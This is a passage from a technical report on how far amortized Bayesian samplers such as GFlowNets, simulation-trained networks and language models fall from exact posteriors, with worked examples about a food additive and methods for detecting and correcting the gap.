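The loss here is half the average squared log ratio over the training examples. D is the sum of the absolute differences between Q and P_n, which is twice the TV. The coverage factor K is the largest ratio, over all objects, of an object's share of D to its share of the training examples. K is large when the network is wrong mainly about objects it rarely trains on. For longer paths, the same formula compares how often forward and backward sampling visit each path, or each step if the loss is detailed balance.

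Suppose the poorly trained additive sampler picks a theory in one step and trains on its own samples. The differences for the three theories are 0.083, 0.067 and 0.150, so D is 0.30. Theory 3 accounts for half of D but only 5% of the training examples, so K is 10. The average squared log ratio is 0.124, so the loss is 0.062, and the bound on the sum of the two KL divergences is 0.30 × √(2 × 10 × 0.062), or 0.334. The actual sum is 0.234. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to TV, this bound also limits TV to 0.29, much tighter than the 0.94 limit from the worst path.

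The next table compares this sampler with one that gives theory 3 a probability of one in a million and has a Z of 0.24. Each trains either on its own samples or on equal numbers of all three theories.

| Sampler | Training examples | Average squared log ratio | Coverage factor | Bound on the sum of KLs | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained | Its own samples | 0.124 | 10 | 0.334 | 0.234 |
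| Poorly trained | All theories equally | 0.661 | 1.5 | 0.299 | 0.234 |
| Almost never finds theory 3 | Its own samples | 0.00015 | 500,000 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Almost never finds theory 3 | All theories equally | 51.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The worse sampler has the lowest loss in the table, 0.00015. Its engineers would usually measure a loss of zero, because 10,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of including theory 3. Weighting all the theories equally in the loss raises it for both samplers, even though the samplers themselves are the same.

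The theorem still holds for the worse sampler, because the coverage factor rises to 500,000 as the loss falls. But Hu and colleagues note that this factor can't be calculated in practice, because the calculation requires P_n. Random exploration gives every object some training, but with 10^30 possible theories, each would get very little.

### Errors that training can't remove

Hu and colleagues also show what happens when training settles down, meaning that the gradient of the loss is close to zero and further small adjustments barely help. The sum of the KL divergences is then at most

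D × (√K × ε + a multiple of the gradient's size).

The term ε is the part of the imbalance that no small change to the network's parameters would reduce. If the network were a table with a separate adjustable number for every step, ε would be zero. In a real network, the same parameters affect many steps, so correcting one step can disturb another, and training can stop at a zero gradient while the network still samples from the wrong distribution.

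If the training examples come from a fixed distribution, or one that changes slowly enough, the expected sum of the KL divergences after T training steps is at most

C × ε + C / √(T + t₀),

where C and t₀ are constants. Eventually, making the second term half as large takes about four times as many steps, while the first stays the same however long training runs. This rate assumes that the coverage factor stays bounded throughout and that the loss is smooth and well conditioned. Hu and colleagues say these conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks. Without a value for C, the formula gives the rate of improvement but not the size of the error at any particular time.

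Many GFlowNets build graphs, such as molecules or causal diagrams, and use graph neural networks to choose the next step. These networks describe each node by repeatedly collecting information from its neighbors, so two nodes in different positions can end up with identical descriptions. The network then has to treat them alike, no matter how long it is trained.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, built cases where this makes balance impossible. In one, adding an edge in two different places leads to graphs with rewards of 4 and 8, but the network can't distinguish the two actions and gives each the same probability. In an experiment with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the sampler stayed at even odds throughout training, a TV of 0.4. In this report's terms, that is an approximation gap. When the objects are trees built by attaching one edge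 at a time, the problem disappears, because a suitable graph network can represent any distribution over them.

There are at least two remedies. Da Silva and colleagues gave the network the graph that each action would produce, which solved their test cases. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) shows that adding random numbers to the network's input also works. With this change, the sampler can approximate any distribution in tasks that build graphs edge by edge. But training may not find a distribution that the network can represent, and the paper reports that single GFlowNets often fail on simple distributions with several modes, even in fairly small spaces.

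### Where an imbalance does the most damage

Two steps with the same loss can distort the final distribution by different amounts. da Silva and colleagues start with a perfectly balanced system, add some extra flow δ to one step, and let it run on to the finished objects below. If F is the original total flow, then

δ/(F + δ) × (1 − S) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − m),

where S is the combined target probability of all the objects below that step and m is the smallest target probability among them.

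In the two-step additive sampler, suppose the flow from the start to "not inert" is 20% too high. The step should carry 0.16 units, so the excess is 0.032, and TV is between 0.045 and 0.077, depending on how theories 2 and 3 share the excess. If instead the flow into theory 3 is 20% too high, the excess is 0.012 and TV is 0.031. Both steps have the same loss, (log 1.2)² or 0.033, because the loss measures ratios, but the first error moves more probability because its step carries more flow.

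An ordinary average of step losses does not account for this difference. da Silva and colleagues weighted each step in inverse proportion to the number of finished objects reachable from it, so that the early steps would not dominate the loss. This sped up training on evolutionary trees and sets but made little difference on sequences and grids. The weighting is not a general fix, since Lei and colleagues later found this loss the least accurate of seven methods on their grids.

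The same experiments show how far such samplers can be from the target, even on standard test problems small enough to check. During training, TV ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on sequences and grids, 0.2 to 0.3 on evolutionary trees, and 0.05 to 0.10 on sets.

### Testing a sampler on small subsets

Because the loss is an uncertain guide to sampling accuracy, da Silva and colleagues propose a direct test called flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). For a small random batch of finished objects, it compares each object's share of the batch's total probability under the sampler with its share of the batch's total reward. FCS is the total variation distance between these two sets of shares, averaged over many batches. The test doesn't require the total reward over all objects, but it does require the sampler's probability for each object in the batch, which may mean summing or estimating the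 probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

In the additive example, a batch could be any two of the three theories. For theories 1 and 3, the poorly trained sampler's shares are 0.917 and 0.083 and the reward shares are 0.70 and 0.30, so the total variation (TV) distance is 0.217. The TV is 0.264 for theories 2 and 3 and 0.004 for theories 1 and 2. The average over the three pairs is 0.16, close to the true TV of 0.15.

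If every batch of a given size has some chance of being selected, FCS is zero only when the sampler matches its target distribution exactly. In experiments, FCS ranked samplers much as total variation (TV) did, with rank correlations of 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and was up to a thousand times faster to compute.

More popular measures did much worse. These include counting the high-reward objects a GFlowNet finds, averaging the rewards of its best finds, and comparing the average reward of its samples with the average under the target. Da Silva and colleagues tested these measures on two GFlowNet variants trained without requiring the flow into a finished object to equal its reward. They proved that a variant trained this way can reach zero loss and still sample from the wrong distribution.

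The faulty variants scored better than a standard GFlowNet on all three measures and found more high-reward objects. They scored 100% on the measure based on average reward, while the standard GFlowNet, which had learned the distribution accurately, scored between 81% and 97%. FCS ranked the models correctly. The researchers suspect that some of the experiments in the papers that introduced these variants left out the rule.

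For an AI that reports probabilities, high-reward objects are the theories that best explain the data. A sampler that finds many of these theories may be useful for generating ideas, but the AI's reports will be wrong if the sampler draws them at the wrong rates.

FCS still depends on how the batches are chosen. In da Silva and colleagues' implementation, each batch contains the objects that a fixed sampling policy reaches. If that policy were the additive sampler that had never found theory 3, every batch would contain only theories 1 and 2, and FCS would be zero.

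### Objects outside the training set

A network doesn't need to visit every object if it can learn patterns that carry over to the others. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) show that visiting most of the space doesn't ensure this. Their sampler builds fixed-size sets of numbered items, and a set's reward depends on the total value of its items. During training, they never let it add item 1. The remaining sets made up more than 90% of the space, but the sampler failed to learn the target distribution because nothing in its training revealed item 1's value. A sampler that mixed its own choices with random ones succeeded.

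They also derive a bound on TV that reflects this. Apart from constants, the bound is the square root of the average squared log ratio multiplied by a factor that measures how unevenly the training examples cover all objects. Sets containing item 1 have zero training probability, so the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Stronger guarantees are possible if new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Da Silva and colleagues obtained theirs from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's average error on new data using its error on a sample. They drew 30,000 paths independently and used 60% of them to find a provisional distribution over the network's weights. They then trained a final distribution on all the paths and evaluated the bound on the 12,000 not used for the provisional one. With high probability, the average FCS on new batches is at most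 the measured FCS plus an allowance that grows with the KL divergence from the final distribution to the provisional one. If that divergence were 1,000 nats, the allowance at 95% confidence would be at most about 0.20.

The new bounds were the first of this kind for GFlowNets that ruled anything out. On all four test problems, they were below 1, the highest value FCS can take. But they require paths drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas ordinary GFlowNet training chooses new paths partly based on what the network has already learned. The bounds also don't cover objects that this distribution doesn't reach, such as the sets containing item 1.

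Further bounds in the same paper can't be computed for a real system, but they show that, for a fixed number of examples, generalization becomes harder to guarantee as paths get longer and as the target distribution becomes more sharply peaked. Both conditions are likely in scientific reasoning, where a detailed theory takes many steps to build and each new experiment tends to concentrate the posterior on fewer theories.

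## Measured gaps where the exact posterior is known

Researchers can measure the inference gap directly only on problems whose posterior they can obtain without the network. They can do this by listing every hypothesis, choosing a model simple enough that Bayes' rule gives a formula, or running Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) until its remaining error is negligible. On such problems, learned posteriors range from almost exact to no better than the prior.

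### Causal graphs small enough to enumerate

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second, and its arrows never form a loop. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs, few enough for a computer to score them all. Deleu used five-variable graphs to check GFlowNets that build a graph one arrow at a time. In each test, Deleu generated 100 observations from a random graph, computed the exact posterior over all possible graphs given those observations, and trained a GFlowNet to sample from that posterior.

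The comparison also requires the sampler's exact probability for each graph. Deleu computed it by sending one unit of flow through the partly built graphs and recording how much reached each finished graph. This method becomes impractical at seven variables.

The distance measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. It stays finite even when one distribution gives zero probability to outcomes that the other considers possible.

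| Training objective | Training examples | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance (modified) | With exploration | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | With exploration | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance | Its own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| KL(Q to P_n) | Its own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| KL(Q to P_n) | With exploration | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

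On five variables, a divergence of 0.0005 means the total variation distance is at most about 0.03, while 0.277 means it is at least 0.28. The two trajectory balance samplers had the same objective, so the difference came from the graphs they were trained on. Exploration didn't help with the KL objective. That objective is an average over the network's own samples, so Deleu had to reweight other graphs to train on them, and with four or five variables the result was much worse.

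The best of these samplers are more accurate than those of da Silva and colleagues, whose total variation distances on standard test problems ranged from about 0.05 to 0.8. Deleu also built a version that infers the strength of each arrow as well as its presence. Its probabilities for individual arrows had a root mean square error of 0.018, compared with 0.215 for the best of seven other methods.

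The two MCMC methods among those seven did worst, with errors of 0.357 and almost no correlation with the exact probabilities. MCMC is therefore a reliable reference only when someone has checked that the chains have converged.

More data can make it harder to sample accurately, because adding one arrow to a graph can then change its reward enormously. Deleu saw signs of this in measurements of 11 signaling proteins. With 100 measurements, the sampler's log probabilities rose almost one for one with the log rewards. With about 4,200, they rose by only 0.78 for each unit of log reward. At that rate, a graph that should be sampled 1,000 times as often as another is sampled only about 220 times as often.

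Engineers could shrink these swings by dividing every log reward by a constant, but that changes the target distribution. In the additive example, dividing by two would raise the probability of theory 3 from 0.20 to 0.26 and the chance of harm from 0.285 to 0.341, even with perfect training. Deleu suggests starting with a large divisor and gradually lowering it to one.

### Networks trained on simulated data

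*A Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans et al., 2022) tested neural posterior estimation and its main alternatives, and found that every method could produce overconfident posteriors, whose stated ranges contain the true value less often than they should. Combining several networks reduced the overconfidence.

Newer networks can do much better on the kinds of data they trained on. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network to handle many statistical models. It takes the data and a description of the prior and the likelihoods, and outputs a Gaussian posterior. Training covered models with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations.

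The reference for 144 test problems was the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of MCMC, run for four million draws on each. On 30 problems with closed-form posteriors, the long runs had an error of only 0.0006 in the posterior mean. The network's error was 0.047 on 18 of those 30 problems and 0.053 on the 144. Each error is a distance across all the unknowns together, and the priors typically gave each unknown a standard deviation between about 0.5 and 1. A single forward pass took about 15 milliseconds.

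A Gaussian can't represent separate modes, so posteriors with several modes need a more flexible output. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) tested a flow network, which gradually transforms random noise into posterior samples, on a problem with two unknowns and a posterior with eight modes arranged in a circle. Its samples covered all eight, with a KL divergence of 0.273 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.059. MCMC was slightly closer, at 0.254 and 0.053, but took 2.76 seconds per problem, compared with 0.82 for the network. Deleu's best samplers had a Jensen-Shannon divergence about a hundred times smaller than either method, though on a different kind of problem.

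In another of their experiments, each problem had 20 unknown coefficients, and the prior allowed only K fixed sets of values for them. The network saw between 10 and 30 noisy measurements. With five possible sets, the 95% intervals from a Set Transformer, a network that compares the measurements with one another, contained the true coefficients 99.9% of the time. With 50 sets, the figure was only 62.3%, and it was 31.5% for Deep Sets, a simpler network that processes each measurement separately and adds up the results.

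Exact inference would have been almost as accurate with 50 sets as with five, because the sets were so far apart that ten measurements would have identified the right one almost with certainty. Nearly all of this error was therefore inference gap. With 50 sets, Deep Sets had a larger error than ridge regression (6.24 against 4.82), a standard method that treats each problem separately and doesn't use the list.

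A network can also fail on a problem that a student could solve by taking averages. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, studied designs with two parts. A summary network condenses the data into a list of numbers, and an inference network turns those numbers into a posterior. If the summary omits something relevant, even a perfect inference network can't recover it. They call the loss a representation gap:

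representation gap = average of KL( P(h | data) to P(h | summary) ).

In one test, the networks had to infer 64 unknown means from ten observations. The exact posterior depends on the data only through the sample averages. Yet networks trained the ordinary way on 100,000 simulations learned nothing about some combinations of the unknowns.

Olischläger and colleagues trace this to a loop in the training. If part of the summary carries no information about some unknown, the inference network learns to ignore that part and falls back on the prior. But the summary network improves only through signals that pass back through the inference network, and no signal passes back through an input that the inference network ignores. That part of the summary therefore stays uninformative or improves very slowly.

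If the noise in that test has a standard deviation of 1, the ten observations should narrow each unknown's standard deviation from 1 to 0.30. Each direction the network fails to learn then adds an average of 1.2 nats (½ × log 11) to KL(P_n to Q).

A network stuck in the loop gives answers that are too vague because it has ignored evidence, which is a different failure from overconfidence. For the additive, it would report 0.157, like the small network that couldn't interpret the trial.

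Adding a second training objective, predicting the posterior mean from the summary, closed the gap in that test. It also improved results in three of four realistic applications, including one that analyzed images of galaxies whose light was bent by gravity. The exception was a study of gut microbes in mice, where most of the networks' summaries already contained nearly all the useful information.

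### Data unlike the training data

Those results come from data like the training data. Ko and Domke's network became much less reliable on datasets far larger than those it was trained on. On simulated problems within the training range, its 90% intervals contained 87.5% of the true values. Coverage was 91% with up to 400 observations, beyond the training maximum of 256, but fell to 57% with up to 1,024. A correctly centered Gaussian interval would have to be less than half its proper width to have coverage that low.

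One likely reason is that more observations narrow the exact posterior, so an error of the same size is larger relative to its width. A developer who tested only up to 400 observations would have found no sign of the problem.

Ko and Domke also tried to correct the answers by importance sampling, which draws from Q and weights each draw by its prior times its likelihood, divided by its probability under Q. When only the number of observations exceeded the training range, this reduced the error in the posterior mean from 0.080 to 0.002. When only the number of unknowns exceeded the range, the error in the mean fell from 0.134 to 0.068, but the error in the covariance, which describes the posterior's spread, rose from 0.234 to 0.323.

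At least this network can't accept every unfamiliar problem, because each type of likelihood needs its own small input module. Ko and Domke had to train a new module before they could analyze a new type of count data. A system that answers questions in English has no such barrier, so it will accept a question about an unfamiliar kind of additive as readily as one about aspirin.

Sometimes only one observation is unusual. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, began with a network that estimates the mean of a bell curve. The prior for the mean was centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so was the noise around it. If someone adds a false measurement x to n genuine ones, the exact posterior mean shifts on average by

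x / (n + 2).

Adding a false value of 100 to ten genuine measurements shifts the exact posterior mean by 8.3, far outside the range that is plausible under the prior. The network's estimate shifted by almost exactly the same amount, so the inference gap in the posterior mean was close to zero even though the estimate was badly wrong. The error came from the assumed model, which doesn't allow for false measurements.

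The results were less clear-cut for the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how quickly people choose between two options. The model assumes that evidence accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. It also includes a non-decision time for perceiving the stimulus and making the physical response.

On 471 clean simulated datasets of 200 responses each, the network was about as accurate as MCMC. Both had a typical error of 0.014 seconds in the non-decision time, though the network's posterior was slightly wider (0.015 seconds, against 0.012 for MCMC).

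Wu and colleagues then added a single false response. When it was very fast, the network underestimated the non-decision time and overestimated the distance between the boundaries. The exact posterior would have shifted too, because the model requires the non-decision time to be shorter than the fastest response. Some of the error therefore comes from applying Bayes' rule to data that break the model's assumptions.

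But when Wu and colleagues added more responses of 0.01 seconds, the network's average estimate of the non-decision time became negative. An exact posterior could not give a negative estimate under a prior that allows only positive times, so at least this part of the error came from the network. Very slow responses of 20 seconds in one condition also made the estimated speed of evidence accumulation more extreme in a second condition, whose data were unchanged.

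To make the networks more robust, Wu and colleagues replaced 10% of the training data with draws from distributions that produce outliers. For the bell curve, the Cauchy distribution, which often yields extreme values, worked best. With it, far outliers made up about 1.3% of the training data, and the network learned to give them almost no influence. With two milder distributions, far outliers made up less than 0.2%, and the estimates again became sensitive to very extreme values. Wu and colleagues think this happened because the training data contained no values that extreme.

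Robust training replaces the assumed model with one that allows for errors in the data. The new model has a different exact posterior, so the training doesn't bring the network closer to the original one. It also changes what the AI's answer means, and for the AI to be honest, the developer should disclose that change.

### Posteriors inferred in context

In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained networks that take a whole dataset as context, much as a language model takes a prompt, and output a posterior over the parameters of a statistical model. They tested both directions of the KL divergence as training objectives.

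Where Bayes' rule gives a formula for the posterior, the gap was measured with a symmetric version of the KL divergence, normalized to make problems of different sizes comparable. For the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, networks trained on KL(Q to P_n) scored between 0.017 and 0.035, while the prior scored 44.3. In linear regression with 100 unknowns, where the formula for the exact posterior is equally simple, one such network scored 104.5, more than half the prior's 186.8.

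For nonlinear regression, the reference was a set of MCMC chains, and the measure was the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far samples from one distribution would have to move to match samples from the other. On the smallest problem, samples from the prior and from one of the best networks both scored 11.21, so by this measure the network was no better than the prior.

The inference network did much better on prediction. Its average squared error was 0.39, compared with 65.9 for the prior and 0.31 and 0.37 for two kinds of MCMC. Both results can hold because the unknowns here are the weights of a small neural network. Swapping two of its hidden units changes the order of the weights but not the function they compute, so very different weights can make identical predictions. Mittal and colleagues also warn that MCMC gives only a crude reference on problems like this.

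Similarly, an honest AI could predict liver damage well and still be unreliable about which theory explains it. Regulators would notice this if they asked what would happen at a much higher dose, where theories with the same predictions for today's buyers might differ.

Neither training objective was better throughout. In a problem with two clusters, swapping the clusters' labels gives an equally good solution, so the posterior has separate modes. With a flexible output, the transformer trained on KL(P_n to Q) had a squared distance of 1.20 from the MCMC samples. The distance was 3.00 when it was trained on KL(Q to P_n), and 4.01 for the prior. This fits the tendency of KL(Q to P_n) to drop modes.

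On nonlinear regression with a Gaussian output, the transformer trained on KL(P_n to Q) had a prediction error of 49.7, compared with 0.42 for the one trained on the other objective. This is probably because a single Gaussian that covers many modes puts much of its probability between them.

The same objective also did much worse on data from a process the assumed model didn't describe, with an error of 14.7 against 0.155 in one case. But it had already failed on familiar data, so the unfamiliar data may not have been the cause.

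Transformers can come very close to exact inference on some tasks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers trained on puzzles with closed-form posteriors, such as tracking the hidden state of a random process, matched the exact answers to within about a thousandth of a bit. The puzzles had too many variants for the transformers to memorize the answers, but the test puzzles followed the same rules as the training puzzles.

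### Language models

A language model also conditions on its context, so in-context learning is a kind of amortized prediction. It is harder to test whether this prediction is Bayesian, because nobody knows the model's prior. Researchers can still test for properties that every Bayesian reasoner must have, whatever the prior.

One such property is that adding a model's own samples to its context should not change its predictions on average, because those samples contain no new information about the world. Suppose a model puts the chance that the next buyer falls ill at 0.285. We sample an outcome for that buyer from the model, add it to the context, and ask for the chance that the following buyer falls ill. The new answer will be higher if the sampled outcome was illness and lower otherwise, but its average over many such runs should still be 0.285.

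Falck and colleagues (2024) tested this property, known as the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. These results are evidence against treating those models' answers as posterior probabilities under any fixed prior, but they don't measure how far the answers are from the particular posterior a designer might want.

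The order of the data can also cause errors. When observations are interchangeable, the exact posterior does not depend on their order. Mittal and colleagues built this property into most of their networks, but language models read text in sequence and are not guaranteed to have it. A model might therefore give a different chance of harm depending on whether it reads the toxicology report or the sales figures first.

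Researchers can measure how far a model is from a specific posterior if they design the task. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. The user had hidden preferences, and a program computed the exact posterior over them from the user's earlier choices. The language models improved much less from round to round than the program did. Training them to imitate the program's predictions helped considerably, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of recommendation.

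In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Edward Hu and colleagues (2024) used GFlowNet training to fine-tune a language model to sample hidden text, such as the reasoning that connects a question to its answer, in proportion to its posterior probability. In a simple demonstration with a known target, the fine-tuned model learned to pick random whole numbers almost evenly. For reasoning in ordinary language, nobody can list all the possible texts, so the researchers judged the method mainly by its results on practical tasks.

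Even a perfect sampler of this kind would only match a posterior defined by the original language model's probabilities. If that model assigned a low probability to the text of theory 3, the sampler would reproduce that bias. All these studies used models older than those in use in late 2026, so their scores may not carry over to current systems.

### How far the measurements carry over

The table gathers the main figures for numerical problems. "Familiar" means that the test data resembled the training data.

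| Problem | Reference | Measure | Familiar? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs, five variables (Deleu) | Full enumeration | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Yes | 0.0005 with exploration, 0.277 without |
| Many statistical models (Ko and Domke) | Long NUTS runs | Error in posterior mean | Yes | 0.053 |
| The same network, up to 1,024 observations (Ko and Domke) | True values | Coverage of 90% intervals | No | 57% |
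| Eight modes (Shreshtth and colleagues) | True posterior | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Yes | 0.059 |
| Fifty possible sets of coefficients (Shreshtth and colleagues) | True values | Coverage of 95% intervals | Yes | 31.5% and 62.3% |
| 64 unknown means (Olischläger and colleagues) | Closed form | Directions left unlearned | Yes | Some remain after 100,000 simulations |
| Linear regression, 100 unknowns (Mittal and colleagues) | Closed form | Symmetric KL divergence | Yes | 104.5 (prior: 186.8) |
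| Nonlinear regression, smallest problem (Mittal and colleagues) | MCMC | Squared Wasserstein distance | Yes | 11.21 (prior: 11.21) |
| Mean of a bell curve, one false value (Wu and colleagues) | Closed form | Shift in posterior mean | No | Almost identical to exact |

In each of these problems, somebody had written down the prior, the likelihood and a complete list of unknowns. An open-ended question in natural language, such as one about a new additive, comes with none of these, and the possible explanations may include some that nobody has thought of.

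The causal graphs are the closest match in one respect, because a scientific theory is also a discrete object that a system can build piece by piece. But a computer could score all 29,281 graphs, and the reward took little compute to calculate. Ko and Domke's network resembles a general question-answering system in that it must handle models it has never seen. Its results beyond 256 observations are probably more relevant than those within the training range, because people will often ask an honest AI about things its training didn't cover.

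The flight recommendations come closest in form, since the model reads and answers in ordinary language. Even there, the researchers could compute the exact posterior only because they invented the user and limited the user's possible preferences.

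## Detecting and reducing the gap when the exact posterior is unknown

An auditor usually can't compare a working system's reports with the exact posterior, because nobody has computed it. But the auditor may be able to simulate cases from the prior, or to calculate prior times likelihood for one theory at a time. Either allows some useful checks, and calculating prior times likelihood also lets engineers correct an answer after training.

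### Calibration on simulated cases

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs only a prior, a simulator and the sampler itself. For the additive network, it would run as follows:

1. Draw a theory from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a rat trial under that theory.
3. Give the network the simulated result and draw, say, 19 theories from it.
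4. Look up the chance of harm under each theory, and count how many of the 19 draws have a lower chance than the true theory. This count is the truth's rank.
5. Repeat several hundred times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network samples from the exact posterior, all 20 possible ranks should be equally common. Among the simulated trials with any given result, the true theories follow the exact posterior. The truth is therefore one more draw from the same distribution, and is equally likely to land in any position. With only three theories, many draws will tie with the truth. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) handles this by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions.

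The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. If the network's distributions are too narrow, the true value often falls above or below most of the draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. The overconfidence measured in simulation-trained networks would produce this pattern. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias produces a slope. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar, which can take a lot of computation with MCMC but takes little with an amortized network.

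The result is an average over simulated cases, and Talts and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing about any single observation. It also provides little information about very improbable theories, because they will almost never be true in a few hundred simulations.

### A network that ignores the evidence

Suppose the network ignores the rat trial and always returns the prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. In the simulations, the true theories also come from the prior, so they have the same distribution as the network's draws. The ranks are therefore uniform, and the network passes.

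The network's reports are also calibrated, because it always gives a 0.157 chance of harm and harm occurs in 15.7% of the simulated cases. If the trial can only show raised or normal enzymes, exact inference gives a 0.285 chance of harm in the 30% of simulated cases with raised enzymes and 0.102 in the other 70%. A guardrail that blocks additives above a 0.20 chance of harm would block every additive with raised enzymes if it used the exact posterior, and none if it used the network. Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.128 on the additive the company asked about, so calibration doesn't guarantee that a report is close to the exact posterior.

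Modrák and colleagues show that simulation-based calibration can detect this failure, which many statisticians had thought impossible, if the number compared in step 4 depends on the data as well as the theory. They recommend using the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated trial result under a given theory. The auditor would look up the likelihood for each drawn theory and compare it with the likelihood for the true theory. With exact inference, the true theory's likelihood would be higher as often as it was lower. For the network that returns the prior, it is higher in 30% of comparisons with a single draw and lower in only 16%, because true theories tend to fit the data simulated from them better than theories picked at random do.

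In an experiment with two unknown means and three observations, checking the likelihood detected a sampler that returned the prior after a handful of simulations. Detecting a sampler that ignored one observation took about 20 simulations. When the sampler ignored one observation out of 20, the discrepancy in the likelihood of the whole dataset was still small after 1,000 simulations, but checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. An auditor therefore needs some idea of which evidence the network ignores.

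Errors can also cancel. Modrák and colleagues built a sampler that erred in one direction when the data had a positive average and in the other when they didn't, so the overall histogram was flat. They found it hard to think of accidental mistakes that would cancel so neatly. They also prove that the ratio of the exact posterior probability to the sampler's would expose any error, but calculating it requires knowing the exact posterior, which would make the test unnecessary.

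Some training methods reward calibration directly, but Olischläger and colleagues point out that these can't distinguish a good posterior from the prior either. They propose instead to check the network's internal summary of the data, using a diagnostic that finds the combination of unknowns the summary tracks worst and reports the correlation. A value near zero means the summary contains almost no information about that combination. When the auditor uses simulated true values, the highest possible correlation is below one because the data don't determine those values exactly. In their example with 64 unknown means and ten observations of each, it would be about 0.95 if the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

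### Importance weights

An auditor who can calculate prior times likelihood can examine the answer to one particular question, using the same importance weights with which Ko and Domke corrected their network:

weight(h) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Q(h).

The corrected report is the average chance of harm, with each draw weighted in this way. For the poorly trained additive sampler, the weights are 0.14/0.55, 0.10/0.40 and 0.06/0.05, or 0.255, 0.25 and 1.2. Each draw of theory 3 gets nearly five times the weight of a draw of either other theory, which makes up for the sampler drawing theory 3 too rarely.

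Unequal weights waste draws, since a few of them dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same and falls toward one when one draw has nearly all the weight. For the additive sampler, it approaches 68% of the number of draws as that number grows.

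Suppose 20 draws contain theory 1 eleven times, theory 2 eight times and theory 3 once. The corrected report is then exactly 0.285, with an effective sample size of 13.6. But 36% of runs miss theory 3. In those runs the weights are almost equal, at 0.255 and 0.25, so the effective sample size is close to its maximum of 20 and the check passes. Yet the corrected answer in those runs averages about 0.131, which is further from 0.285 than the sampler's uncorrected average of 0.171.

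The correction is still worth making because it reduces how often a guardrail set at 0.20 allows the sale, from three times in four to about 36% of the time. With the weights, the guardrail allows the sale only when theory 3 is missing from the draws.

When the unknowns are continuous, the weights may have no upper limit, and an average can look stable until one enormous weight appears. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) deals with this by fitting a standard curve to the largest weights and replacing them with the values the curve predicts. With 2,000 draws, the version described in *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) uses the largest 134. The curve's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have finite variance when k is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, and in practice the estimates become unreliable above about 0.7.

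This diagnostic is good at detecting distributions that are too narrow. In the example of absorption and clearance rates, the best distribution that treats the rates as independent has a variance of 0.36 in the direction where both rates rise together, while the exact posterior has 1.8. The theoretical value of k is then 1 − 0.36/1.8, or 0.8, which is over the limit. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) notes that no adjustment of the weights can correct a Q that is too far from the target. The engineers would therefore need a better distribution or another method.

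Pareto k is much worse at detecting missing theories. If Q gave theory 3 a probability of one in a million, the theory's weight would be 60,000, but a sample of 2,000 draws would include it only 0.2% of the time. In nearly every run, k would depend only on the weights of theories 1 and 2.

### The same ratio for every theory

Dividing prior times likelihood by the exact posterior probability gives 0.30 for every theory about the additive. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a check by replacing the exact posterior with Q, calculating the ratio for several theories, and measuring how much its logarithm varies. These ratios are the importance weights, so for the poorly trained sampler they are again 0.255, 0.25 and 1.2.

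The variance is zero only if the ratio is constant. Since the probabilities in Q must add up to one, a constant ratio makes Q equal to P_n. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any problem where the likelihood is known and the check covers every theory with nonzero posterior probability. A loss based on this variance therefore meets the Scientist AI requirement that only the exact posterior minimizes the training objective. Engineers can also compute this loss without knowing the true theory, so they can train on real observations whose causes are unknown.

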